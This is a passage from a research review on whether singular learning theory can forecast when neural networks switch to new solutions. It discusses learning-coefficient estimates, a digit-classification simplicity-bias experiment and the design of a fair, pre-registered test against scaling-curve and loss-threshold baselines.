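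In May 2024, Murfet told Filan that if we know two different solutions to a problem and can estimate their coefficients, we can use the theory to work out which one Bayesian learning favors. He was more hopeful about doing this for similar solutions, where training could take either of two next steps, than for solutions far apart in parameter space. He said the theory offers "pretty reasonable, grounded predictions that you might then go and test", but that it was still unclear whether these transitions matter in very large models.

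In a September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) described the critical dataset size at which the preferred solution changes from a simple one to a more accurate one. He called predicting particular abilities from scaling laws "much harder and noisier and just inherently uncertain". He still hoped that singular learning theory would let researchers anticipate a dangerous failure before it arises, in which a model's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. Such a forecast would describe how a model will generalize, but would not give a date.

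More recent work is mainly about control. In its review of 2024, Timaeus describes its aim as understanding "how training data ultimately gives rise to model behavior". In January 2026, Wang and Murfet reported that they could use the theory to choose training data that shifts networks from one bracket-matching algorithm to another. Steering has a practical advantage over forecasting here because the researchers can work with networks that already have each solution.

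### Estimating the complexity of a missing solution

To predict the switch to C, a forecaster needs C's loss and learning coefficient before any network has found C. The usual estimator of the learning coefficient won't work, because it starts its random walk from a network that already has the solution. The forecaster also has to know that C exists, since an overlooked solution could replace B at any time.

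In a related criticism of the work on transient abilities, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that Carroll and colleagues could give only a qualitative account because they had no way to estimate the complexity of the ideal estimators directly. Compressing a program that implements a solution provides such an estimate, but only if someone can already write that program.

Researchers can also produce the missing solution artificially. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) does this for networks that judge whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. Each image contains three clues: the digit's shape, its color, and a small watermark. Color is easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark can be highly informative, but a network has to memorize many random patterns to use it.

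For each clue, the group made a separate training set in which they shuffled the other two, so that a network could learn only that clue. They measured complexity by adding up the network's extra loss on new examples until it had converged. By this measure, a clue is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then calculated the total cost of relying on each clue with $N$ training examples:

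$$\text{cost} = \text{complexity} + N \times \text{loss}$$

The complexity method predicts that a network will use the clue with the lowest total complexity for its dataset size. To test this, researchers trained new networks on datasets of many sizes. They then shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell, which shows how much a network relies on that clue. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. As expected, networks stopped relying on color at smaller dataset sizes when it was less reliable, and they needed more data to adopt the watermark when there were more patterns to memorize. The method also predicted when networks would stop relying mainly on the digit's shape, which they used most at intermediate dataset sizes before switching to the watermark.

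This is probably the best evidence that researchers can estimate competing solutions separately and then predict where a network will switch. The measure is closely related to the learning coefficient. If the extra loss on new examples is $\lambda/n$, adding it up over the first $n$ examples gives about $\lambda \log n$, the complexity penalty in the free energy formula. But that relation holds for an ideal Bayesian learner, and Marty and colleagues did not estimate $\lambda$ for their networks.

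The networks also switched gradually between clues. Near the predicted point they used both, while the calculation allowed only one at a time. The experimenters had designed the images, so they knew every clue and could shuffle each one, which isn't possible for an unknown ability in ordinary text.

If a problem has easier versions, a forecaster could instead measure the coefficient for those and extrapolate. For example, they could measure it for two- and three-digit addition and extrapolate to four digits. This would fail if the network solved the harder problem in a different way. Lakkapragada measured how the coefficient changes with problem difficulty in polynomial regression, low-rank linear networks and low-rank autoencoders. Some results matched known scaling laws, but others departed clearly from the theory.

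### A fair test

A fair test would measure whether complexity estimates improve forecasts of abilities that the forecaster hasn't yet seen in the network being tested. Billa's eight tasks, which include sorting and multiplication, would suit this test because the networks are small and the abilities emerge at different times.

The experimenters would first train small networks on one task each and measure the loss and coefficient of every solution. They would then use these measurements to predict what a larger network trained on all the tasks together will learn at each dataset size. They would settle the details of the method on some tasks and keep the rest for a single final test, registering all predictions beforehand. Because the formula depends on the number of examples, they should train networks on fixed datasets of different sizes, with many seeds at each size, until the abilities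 stop changing. A separate experiment could test whether the same estimates predict the order of events within a training run.

The other methods should get the same data and the same amount of compute. At a minimum, the comparison should include:

- a scaling curve fitted to the scores of smaller networks, and another fitted to the probability of the right answer;
- a loss threshold measured in a smaller network;
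- the typical time or dataset size at which each ability appeared in earlier runs;
- the free energy forecast with every learning coefficient set to the same value.

The last of these matters most for the theory. If the forecast is just as good with equal coefficients, its accuracy comes from the losses alone. It would also be useful to compare forecasts within a run against the effective rank of the network's representations. In the public language model Pythia-2.8B, Billa found that effective rank changed about 49,000 steps before the model could do a logical deduction task, although it gave no warning on easy benchmarks.

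Equal compute is important because measuring each solution separately can take more compute than training and testing the final network. The estimates are useful only if they carry over to networks that need much more compute. That may be difficult, since Cullen and colleagues found that a generalizing solution's coefficient grows with the network's width.

Ranking eight tasks means predicting the order of 28 pairs, and guessing would get about half right. Pairs of one easy and one hard task should count separately. The test should also include cases where the methods disagree. For example, experimenters could look for an architecture change that alters a solution's coefficient but not its loss. A loss threshold would predict no change in the ability, while the free energy formula might predict that the network skips it or loses it earlier.

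Finally, the test should include some networks that cannot learn the ability, and the scoring should count false alarms and warning time, as Howe did for copying. Howe trained those networks on a single consumer graphics card, so cost is not the main obstacle to a first test. Applying the same approach to the largest models would be much harder because, as Howe points out, their developers usually have one run of each model and no matching runs with the ability blocked.

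As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test of the learning coefficient. Howe notes that earlier studies of warning signs did not score the signs as forecasts. Marty and colleagues predict switches from complexity, but they don't compare their predictions with a scaling law or a loss threshold.
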